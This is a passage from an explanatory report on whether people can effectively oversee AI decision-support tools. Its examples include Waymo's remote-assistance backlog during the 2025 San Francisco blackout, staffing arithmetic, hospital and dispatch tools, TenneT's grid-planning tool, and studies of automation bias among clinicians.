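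Filtering made little difference during the two simpler faults. In the flood, participants with filtering made fewer errors (p = 0.034), meaning they let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm less often. They also kept the reactor under control for longer, which seems to be a better result, although Amazu and colleagues define this as response time for this fault and treat the increase as a drawback. The evidence is modest because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between the two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. A third group, who had filtering and read their procedures on a screen instead of on paper, performed about as well as the group with filtering and paper procedures.

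*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI panel on the same simulated plant. The panel predicted the cause of a fault before the alarm sounded and recommended an exact setting for the controls. About half of 47 graduate students had the panel, and the others had only on-screen procedures. The two papers also share several authors and probably some participants, so they are not independent.

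Students with the panel responded faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lower workload. But they scored lower on questionnaires about situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what the plant was doing and what would happen next. The abstract mentions an increase in awareness, which does not match the comparison between the groups. The final state of the plant was nearly the same in both groups. Abbas and colleagues present these differences as averages and don't test each one for significance, so the smaller ones may be noise.

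In the eye-tracking data, students with the panel looked more at its suggestions and less at the written procedure. This did little harm in the experiment, because the researchers considered the panel's recommended settings close to ideal. But if a recommendation had been wrong, a student who no longer read the procedure would have had little to compare it with. The panel reduced the work of running the plant, but there is no sign that the students used the attention this freed to check the panel.

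Other experiments are more encouraging about decision support. Abbas and colleagues cite Hsieh and colleagues (2012), who gave 32 graduate students a system for identifying the right procedure in an abnormal situation at a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. These results show a benefit for people who need help with a task, but a deployer can't use them to estimate how many of the system's own errors those people would catch.

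### Sharing one person among many machines

A remote operator may have to support hundreds of machines that mostly run by themselves. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long an operator needs to get it going again. If each robot works for ten minutes between two-minute interactions, one operator can handle (10 ÷ 2) + 1 = 6 robots. While the operator deals with one, the other five keep working.

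The formula assumes that the machines take turns. In a real fleet, several may need help at once while at other times none do, so companies usually let a group of staff share the requests. The useful measure is then utilisation, the share of the staff's working time taken up by incoming tasks:

utilisation = (arrival rate × handling time) ÷ number of staff

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each car requests help once every two hours on average, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle. That is 500 requests an hour, or about 4.2 hours of work, which keeps about 4.2 people busy. The fan-out formula gives 241 cars per person, which is nearly the same result.

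Five people could do the work, but with little slack. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary randomly in length, gives an average wait of about 22 seconds with five staff and 5 seconds with six. Six staff would be busy 69% of the time, which looks comfortable and even a little wasteful.

Now suppose each car asks for help 20 times as often, or every six minutes. Answering every request would take about 83 people. Each answer takes 30 seconds, so one person can handle 120 requests an hour, and the company's six staff can handle only 720. If a car cannot move until somebody answers, one person can now keep only 13 cars in service, and six people can keep 78. The other 922 cars wait in the queue, each for more than an hour.

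The staff in this example work as quickly and carefully as before. Each still has enough time and skill to handle the request in front of them, so each would pass an individual test.

### The San Francisco blackout

Something like this happened to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025. Fortune reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city.

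Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they also sometimes sent a request for a remote agent to confirm that the car was making the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of a larger blackout, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

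City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that "stalled" meant out of action for two minutes or more. The number may include some cars more than once, since Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds and the company had only about 2,500 vehicles nationwide at the time.

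At least three stalled cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car in person, and first responders moved at least two of those cars. Waymo gave KQED a slightly different count, with 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders.

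Waymo said the same surge in requests from its cars also caused delays on its hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A dispatcher on hold with Waymo has less time for emergency calls, so the overload spread from Waymo's operators to the city's dispatchers.

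Waymo paused its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon. At a state regulator's conference in January, its representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances." Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that he declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, calling the information a trade secret. At the hearing in March, Waymo also declined to tell the city how long the cars had blocked traffic.

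#### How many people were there to answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 cars. In a letter to Congress published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says its agents wait in a shared pool, answer a request from whichever car sends one, and return to the pool, rather than watching the cars. According to the letter, an average request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer, and the car resolves the vast majority by itself before an agent replies.

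If that is right, 70 agents may well be plenty on an ordinary day. At 30 seconds a request, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or nearly three per car in the fleet. This is an upper limit, because agents need certification for each type of request and some also deal with collisions and the police. An average response time of a few seconds is also a poor guide to the worst hour of the year. If a company answered 99.9% of its requests in ten seconds and the rest in an hour, its average would still be under 14 seconds.

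Outsiders cannot calculate Waymo's utilisation, because the company does not publish the number of requests. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covered seven developers of autonomous vehicles, and all seven refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. The investigation also found no federal standards for remote assistance. To judge whether a fleet has enough staff, a regulator needs the arrival rate of requests, the handling time and the number of staff. For Waymo, only the number of staff is public.

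#### What Waymo changed

Waymo updated its whole fleet so that the cars have information about power outages and can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also told the March hearing that it had revised its response to outages, improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritizing problems. KQED reports that the company could not say how many staff it had added for surges and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into its software.

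The software update mainly reduces the number of human checks. This is probably the right decision for dark traffic lights, since the cars crossed 7,000 of them, without incident by Waymo's account. But it means Waymo dealt with a shortage of human attention partly by reducing review, and a car that misjudges a dark intersection is now less likely to request a human check before it goes. Whether this makes the service safer depends on how often the agents used to correct such mistakes, and Waymo has not published that number either.

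#### The criticism

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble during the blackout was an "operational management failure", because the company could not cope with so many cars needing help at once. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars could block the roads.

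Missy Cummings directs an autonomy and robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the US road safety regulator. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she argued that remote staff are there for the moments when the system does not respond as it should, and that the federal government should require backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

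Backup staff would help but could be expensive. The company in the invented example needs six people on a normal day and 83 in a blackout, so it would have to keep 77 more trained people ready to start within minutes. Koopman's remedy, suspending the service early, reduces the demand instead and seems more realistic for a surge that large. It prevents more cars from getting stuck, but a car already waiting at an intersection may still need help to leave the road.

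More staff may also not be enough if the company handles the queue badly. Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of staff alone would cause. Some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so an agent who answered requests in the order they arrived might free a car that still had nowhere to go. Someone would need a view of the whole street to work out which car to move first, and an agent who deals with one car at a time does not have that view.

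### Why requests for help arrive together

The calculation for a normal day assumed that each car needs help independently of the others, for example because a delivery van is in its way. If so, a large fleet is easy to staff, because the total number of requests stays fairly steady. With an average of 500 requests an hour, nearly every hour would have between 450 and 550, and a surge to 10,000 would almost never happen by chance.

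But cars in the same city share its power grid, weather, mobile networks and public events, and they all run the same software. When one car is unsure what to do at a dark traffic light, hundreds of others are probably facing the same problem. A staffing plan based on average demand can cover ordinary random variation and still fail when many cars need help for the same reason. Waymo's four remote assistance centres, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, provide backup if one centre goes down, but they do not add capacity when all the cars need help at once.

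Alerts can also share a cause and arrive together. In the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, a single cooling system failure caused the alarm flood. In a hospital, a flu outbreak could trigger many sepsis flags in one evening, when the nurses are also busiest with flu patients. The shared cause creates more outputs to check while leaving staff less attention for checking them, and it often makes the situation less like those the tool was developed for.

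Better software does not necessarily remove the problem. According to Waymo's letter, its cars need less help per mile as the software improves, and its staffing will change accordingly. Suppose the cars in the invented example improve until each needs help only once every ten hours. Normal work would then keep less than one person busy, and two staff would be enough. If a blackout still makes every car ask for help every six minutes, the company still needs about 83 people, which is 42 times its normal staff, up from 14 times. Unless the improvements also cover rare events, they let the company run with fewer staff on ordinary days but leave it less prepared when those events happen.

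Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). At one agent for every 43 cars, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 465 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, and it may be right about ordinary demand.

Since July 2026, California has required operators of autonomous vehicles to have a telephone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in the blackout waited more than 50 minutes. Limiting the wait is more useful than setting a minimum number of staff, but a company can meet the limit on ordinary days and still miss it in an emergency. Regulators would have to test the line under a surge in demand to find out whether the company can still answer in time.

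Three days after the rule's deadline, Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco, where more than 100,000 people had come to see the Fourth of July fireworks. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie linked the event to the blackout and asked the state for proof that such systems can handle large incidents. He also cited reports that the manual overrides, which should let emergency workers move a car, had not worked as designed. It is unclear whether a shortage of remote staff played any part this time. Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders, as Pho (2026) reports in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

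Some companies already adjust the number of machines to the number of people. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they become too busy, it can bring in more staff, transfer work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Waymo also reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November 2026. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), the company said that it had tracked the storm, taken cars off the road in advance and then paused the service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked traffic at a flooded intersection, and floodwater disabled another elsewhere in the city. A storm forecast gives a company hours to reduce its fleet, but it would have no such warning of a substation fire.

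## Fitting an AI tool into existing work

An operator can have enough time and attention for a check and still not do it, because the check has no place in the job. The third premise is that the check fits the work closely enough for the person to carry it out. Four questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Does the tool add data entry?
- Does its output arrive at the point of decision, while the operator is still making up their mind?
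- Does it interrupt a more urgent task?
- Who does the checking it creates?

A deployer can watch a few shifts to learn how much data entry the tool would require, what work it would interrupt and who would check its output, even before knowing how accurate the tool is. Data entry takes time on every case, including those where the tool is right. An interruption takes attention from another task, so it may harm a patient other than the one it concerns. If nobody is assigned to check the output, the job falls to whoever happens to receive it.

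### A tool that helped another department

The leaders of Duke University Hospital's intensive care unit wanted to prevent overcrowding. Research had shown that patients with one type of heart attack did not need intensive care, so the leaders asked for an AI tool that would help emergency doctors identify these patients and send them to another ward. According to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, the developers spent a year on the tool, but it failed within three weeks of its launch.

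Emergency staff had to enter data into a system outside their normal workflow, and the benefit went to intensive care. The tool saved them some writing by inserting a justification for the decision into the patient's record, but this evidently did not win them over. They also resented outsiders telling them how to do their job, so it is hard to say how much the data entry alone put them off.

Others of the 15 AI tools at Duke that the article draws on did better. One identified patients with a low-risk pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) who could go home. Its developers asked the emergency staff what made such discharges difficult, learned that the difficulty was arranging follow-up care, and worked on that too. The hospital also began to assess emergency clinicians on how well they identified these patients.

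Duke's tool for chronic kidney disease would have sent more alerts to primary care doctors who already received too many, so the hospital created a post for a clinician who uses the tool to monitor more than 50,000 adults. When the tool flags someone, the clinician reviews the patient's chart and contacts the doctor only if the risk looks real. The checking still takes time, but it is now part of the clinician's job. Chronic kidney disease develops slowly, which leaves time for this review. A remote chart review would probably have come too late for Hart's patient in Nevada.

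### An accurate alert that changed little

A tool can require no data entry and still have little effect. In 2018 and 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested software that monitored emergency calls and estimated, second by second, the likelihood that the patient was in cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. The software put a prominent alert on the dispatcher's main screen without blocking other work. The dispatcher could ignore the alert or follow it by immediately sending an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

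In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned calls flagged by machine-learning software to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group but not in the other. The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes on average in both groups.

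The software identified 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed arrests among all the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. When dispatchers could see the alert, it appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest themselves.

The trial's design partly explains the disappointing result. It included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers without the alert already recognised nine out of ten of those. Following every alert could have raised their recognition rate by at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better, so the alert may have had a modest benefit. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, and what they learned from the alerts may have helped them on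 the other calls.

Dispatchers still missed 22 arrests with the alert in front of them. One likely reason is that about 82% of the alerts were false. The whole centre saw only about five alerts a day, which was probably not enough to overwhelm dispatchers but gave each of them little chance to learn when to trust one. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that they should have provided more training.

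The alert also gave dispatchers very little to check. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software did not explain its predictions. Dispatchers could not see which words had triggered the alert, so the obvious way to test it was to keep questioning the caller, which they were already doing. Consistent with this, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared.

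A stricter protocol could have made more difference than a better screen. If dispatchers had treated every alert as a cardiac arrest, they would have recognised 54 more arrests across both groups. They would also have sent a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 false alarms that had received a lesser response, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. The emergency service is better placed than a dispatcher in the middle of a call to decide whether that is worthwhile.

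### What ambulance crews expect

Proposals for AI in emergency services now go well beyond classifying calls. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians about the technology they use and what they expect from AI. Fifteen worried that AI would add to their mental load or disrupt their attention. Four said it could take too long to use, especially if they had to check its answers against another source.

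An inventory of the crews' equipment shows that nearly every device they use, from the heart monitor to the tablet, already requires their eyes and hands. An AI tool that needs typed questions would take both away from treating the patient.

The tool might also have poor information to work with. Nineteen of the 25 described how information gets distorted as it passes from the caller through the dispatcher to the crew. One had responded to calls about abdominal pain and found patients in full cardiac arrest. A tool that relied on the dispatch notes would start with the same error, and the crew could discover it only on arrival.

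The clinicians already use AI to some extent, mostly away from the patient, to write reports or create training scenarios. Several of the uses they suggested, such as transcribing speech and recording the time of each treatment, would reduce data entry. They also suggested that AI could check their work, although usually people check the AI's. A tool that records treatment times in the background fits the job much better than one that requires conversation during treatment, but somebody still has to check the record.

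These are mostly expectations, since few of the clinicians used AI while treating patients. Twelve of the 25 were basic-level technicians, with about two and a half years' experience on average. The interviews can help identify where a tool might get in the way, but not how much time clinicians would lose to it.

### Planning the grid at TenneT

Grid operators make some of their decisions a day in advance, which leaves much more time to check them. TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. As solar and wind power grow, its operators face more congestion, which occurs when parts of the grid would have to carry more power than they safely can. They can pay power plants to change their output, which is expensive, or change how lines connect at substations, which reroutes the power using existing equipment. But there are far too many possible combinations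 of connections for a person to examine.

TenneT's GridOptions tool searches these combinations. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered nine substations in a part of the Dutch grid with limited capacity. Operators used it in the evening, when they assess whether the grid will be secure the next day. After about an hour of computation, it offered 20 to 30 strategies, each specifying how to configure the substations throughout the day.

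The strategies make different compromises, so one might keep the load on the lines lower while another requires less switching. The tool also calculates whether the grid would stay within its limits if any single element failed, a test known as N-1. The operator chooses a strategy and may consider information that was not available when the tool made its calculations.

#### How operators use it

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) studied the tool in TenneT's control room. An operator first selects the day and data version, then checks the default strategy for congested hours and overloaded parts of the grid. Next, the operator adds the tool's alternatives to the table, compares them, and examines the loads under the most promising one. Drawings of the substations show which switching actions that alternative requires.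 The operator then has to organise the switching, which can involve giving instructions by telephone.

This fits the existing work well. Operators do not have to type in grid data, and they get the results hours before anyone needs to act. The loads come from the same simulation program they use for other work, and the drawings follow a familiar design. They can also compare the tool's strategies with ones they already know. Unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, they have something specific to check and a way to check it.

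All eight senior operators who use the tool took part in the evaluation. Four completed 11 small tasks without help, and the other four needed some assistance. Three of them later rated the tool, giving it the lowest possible workload score and about 92 out of 100 for usability. Their ratings for "well integrated" were lower, at 3 to 4 out of 5. This item in the standard questionnaire refers to how well the tool's own functions fit together, so the ratings provide little evidence of how the tool fits the rest of the control room.

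The ratings are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. TenneT helped evaluate its own tool, and the researchers chose two of the three raters because they had performed very well in the first round. None of the tests included a poor recommendation, so it is unknown whether the operators would have noticed one. Operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping it saves time but removes a chance to notice an unexpected action.

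#### What the design study found missing

Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) point out in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* that GridOptions gives operators advice but does not let them use the tool to refine a strategy. For example, an operator who likes the configuration of one substation but finds the rest of the plan too complicated cannot keep that configuration and have the tool recalculate the rest.

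In two sessions, operators in TenneT's control room explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Their decisions depended heavily on how far ahead they were planning. Forecasts become more certain as a problem approaches, but there is less time to deal with it. Koster and colleagues therefore propose a different way of working with the tool for each stage:

| | Day ahead | Intraday | Real time |
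|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Time pressure | Low | Medium | High |
| What the operator needs | Plans for several possible forecasts | A set of plans to adopt in stages | One plan, quickly |
| How the operator would direct the tool | Choose forecasts and test each plan against the others | Fix some substations and recalculate the rest | Limit the search to one region and a few minutes |

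They identify four problems for a new interface to solve. Operators need control over the calculations, a way to manage the many reports these produce, notification when the state of the grid changes, and continuity from one stage to the next. Some of these needs conflict. An operator who can request more calculations also has more results to compare, which is manageable the evening before but could be a serious burden during an outage. The proposals still need testing with operators.

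AI decision support for transmission grids is at an early stage, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, counts 13 grid operators in Europe, Asia and the US that use partially developed tools to optimise the layout of their networks. Swissgrid, the Swiss grid operator, has gone further on a different task, with an AI tool that determines how much balancing power the grid needs and activates it automatically. Its operators are "on the loop", meaning they oversee the process without approving each activation.

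### What a control room can connect

Security rules also limit how closely a tool can fit into a control room. In North America, grid companies must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Under these standards, companies must keep important control systems inside an electronic security perimeter, which network traffic can cross only through controlled access points. They must record why they permit each kind of traffic and block everything else by default. At the most important control centres, they generally must also test software changes before making them.

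The standards make it difficult to connect a control system directly to a provider's cloud service, though they do not prohibit AI. Frequent model updates are also a problem because the deployer may have to repeat testing and paperwork for each new version.

The core requirements apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A planning tool that operators consult the evening before may not be covered, although the company may still have to protect the grid data the tool uses. A tool that recommends switching during an outage is much more likely to be covered. The real-time support that Koster and colleagues propose would therefore probably face stricter requirements in North America than day-ahead planning does.

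TenneT is not subject to the NERC standards, but the design of GridOptions would make them easier to satisfy. The tool works on copies of the grid model and forecasts, displays its results in a web application, and leaves all switching to the operator. This separation protects the grid, but if a tool cannot receive live data, operators have to enter recent changes by hand or check whether its advice is out of date. A deployer that adds security restrictions after designing the workflow may create the kind of extra work that the emergency staff at Duke rejected.

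### When support saves time

An AI tool does not always slow people down. For *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025) asked 102 Indonesian doctors to assess the patient's ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke and choose a treatment in each of nine written cases. Each doctor had AI advice for three cases, a conventional risk calculator for three, and no support for three.

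| | No support | Conventional calculator | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 72.8 seconds | 62.6 seconds | 63.6 seconds |
| Correct risk assessments | 44.1% | 45.8% | 70.9% |

With AI advice, the doctors were much more accurate and about 12% faster than without support, even though they had more to read. Susanto and colleagues put the saving at 10 seconds and say it may not matter clinically. It could still add up in a clinic where one doctor sees up to 100 patients a day, but only some of those patients need this assessment.

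The conventional calculator saved just as much time, so the speed probably had little to do with AI. Both tools came with the patient's data already filled in and presented a ready-made answer. In the clinics the study was meant to represent, records are mostly on paper, so someone would have to enter the data. If entering it took more than about 10 seconds per patient, the time saving would disappear.

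Doctors had also written the advice that the prototype "AI" gave, and some of them reviewed the correct answers to the cases. The advice was therefore very accurate, yet the doctors in the experiment still misjudged 29% of the cases in which they received it. The result shows that good advice can improve decisions without slowing them down. The time that matters for human oversight is how long doctors would need to catch bad advice, which the experiment does not show.

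Larger savings are possible in other settings. Susanto and colleagues cite a trial of cataract screening in which diagnosis took 2.79 minutes with AI support and 8.52 minutes without it. AI has also reduced the reading workload in mammography screening. Even so, a deployer should measure the time the whole task takes, including data entry and checking.

### Checking as a job

Once a tool does most of a task, checking its output can become a large part of someone's work. Two studies at universities examined what this work is like. Errors there were much less serious than in a hospital, but people had to review many similar outputs, as is common in critical operations.

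Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people with experience grading student work. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most started to grade every answer themselves and compare their grades with the AI's. They could not finish this way, and many found the work frustrating or felt useless.

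They were more positive about checking answers where their judgement was likely to matter. Some concentrated on students just below the pass mark, because a mistake there could fail someone unfairly. Others wanted to look first at the answers the AI was least certain about. When they designed their own interfaces, they added filters and grouped similar answers. Two groups left out the "accept" button for individual answers because it encouraged them to grade everything again.

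This probably makes the job more tolerable, but it may not make the checking more effective. Grading an answer from scratch is slow, but it gives the checker an independent judgement to compare with the AI's. A checker who looks only at uncertain answers will miss the AI's confident mistakes. Some participants also considered choosing the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, which is a poor way to find errors. A nurse who has to approve every medication order cannot choose which ones to check.

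*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* followed eight tutors who reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students over three months. The tutors gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They generally found the amount of work manageable, though one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They disliked the repetition and did not know whether their feedback had any effect, and cutting the workload would not have solved those problems.

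In the ninth week, the researchers added several features to the interface and changed the assistant's behaviour based on the tutors' feedback. The tutors particularly valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page where they could share cases with each other. After the changes, seven of the eight tutors said they felt more capable in the task and clearer about it.

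The tutors still found the work repetitive and were unsure whether their feedback mattered, since it had changed the assistant only once. Although they liked sharing cases, all but one rated their sense of connection to other people the same as before or lower. They also rated the workload somewhat less tolerable, possibly because their own studies became busier towards the end of the semester. These ratings are only a rough guide, because they come from eight tutors who used the new interface for about three weeks.

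The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. A better interface can show such disagreements and give people a place to discuss them, but the deployer has to decide what counts as an error. If a hospital has not decided how much risk of sepsis justifies immediate treatment, two careful nurses may check the same recommendation and reach opposite conclusions, and neither will know whether their own conclusion is correct.

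## Training and the loss of skill

Even when a hospital has settled what counts as an error, a nurse still has to recognise one on the screen. The fourth premise is that the operator can tell a wrong output from a right one. Deployers usually rely on training for this, but a "trained" operator may have any of three abilities:

- Unaided skill is the ability to do the task without the tool, such as judging how ill a patient is by examining them.
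- Tool skill is the ability to operate the software, which includes knowing what a risk score measures and how to enter a correction.
- Error recognition is the ability to notice that a particular output is wrong.

Hart refused the fluids in Nevada because he knew what the dialysis catheter meant. This took almost no tool skill, and a course on the sepsis software would probably not have taught him about the catheter. Tool skill is the easiest of the three to teach and test, so a deployer can have a training certificate for every nurse and still not know whether any of them would catch a mistake.

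Individual operators cannot detect some kinds of error. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Nurses could learn from experience that most alerts were false, but the missed cases produced no alert, so nothing on the screen linked them to the model. Finding out how many cases the model missed required records from the whole hospital.

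### What training costs

If a hospital gives 100 emergency nurses a 20-hour course on AI, other people have to cover 2,000 hours of work, or about 167 twelve-hour shifts. Control room staff also need to practise as a crew, so several people leave the rota at once. They need a simulator and an instructor too. Some laws require deployers to train the people who oversee AI, but a department that is already short of staff still has to cover the shifts.

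Updates to the model require more training, because knowledge of one version's faults goes out of date much sooner than knowledge of how to examine a patient. A nurse who has learned that a tool overestimates risk in dialysis patients may have to unlearn this when the provider corrects the fault, and the new version may have a different weakness. With four updates a year and an hour of retraining for each, the same hospital needs another 400 hours annually.

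The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats reactor operators' skill as perishable and demands a lot of training to maintain it. Under its licensing rules (10 CFR Part 55), an operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep a licence active. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator before resuming the job. Operators also follow a continuous retraining programme in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. They must practise some control actions every year and others every two years, using a simulator for those they do not perform at the plant.

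The required shifts might do little to maintain operators' unaided skill in a highly automated control room, because a quiet shift counts as much as a difficult one. The list of control actions and the operating test are more useful, since they require operators to do things that may not come up in a normal week. A nurse's licence does not normally depend on passing a similar test of whether they can catch a sepsis model's mistakes.

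### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

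| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table also shows that testing staff only while a tool is working well can be misleading. The gap between the least and most experienced groups was less than 3 percentage points when the suggestions were right, but nearly 26 points when they were wrong.

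The effect could be much larger or smaller in a real clinic. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the ratings, and 30% of the suggestions in the main test were wrong, which Sánchez notes is far more than in systems in clinical use. Frequent errors may have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work, although the error-free suggestions at the start probably had the opposite effect. If their accuracy with right and wrong suggestions stayed the same for a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, the inexperienced group would get 76.7% of ratings right overall, only 3 points below its score with right suggestions. An audit of overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

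Experts can also fail to use a skill they have. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which readers detected a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI, but 39% with AI that failed to flag those cancers. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the cancer cases the AI had missed. The experiment had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a lack of knowledge does not easily explain the drop, because the readers detected more of these cancers without AI.

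*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Two studies found that experts were less likely than others to follow wrong advice. In five of the ten studies that compared how experts and others acted on the AI's advice, experts agreed with it less often, much as Rosbach's more experienced pathologists relied less on AI. The other five found no clear relationship. Agreeing less often does not show that experts recognise errors, since an expert who distrusts the tool will also reject some of its good advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

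*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which clinicians resisted wrong AI advice better than laypeople did. Their advantage shrank when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. Expertise therefore seems to protect people better against AI errors when they make their own judgment first.

Some outputs are also much harder to check than others. A radiologist can look again at a region the software has marked, but checking a diagnosis may require nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez offers this as a possible explanation for the results of a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The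 physicians evidently often failed to recognise when the model was right and they were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but the remaining ones are probably harder for a less accurate user to spot.

### Teaching people about AI

One possible remedy is to teach people how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025 by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three cases.

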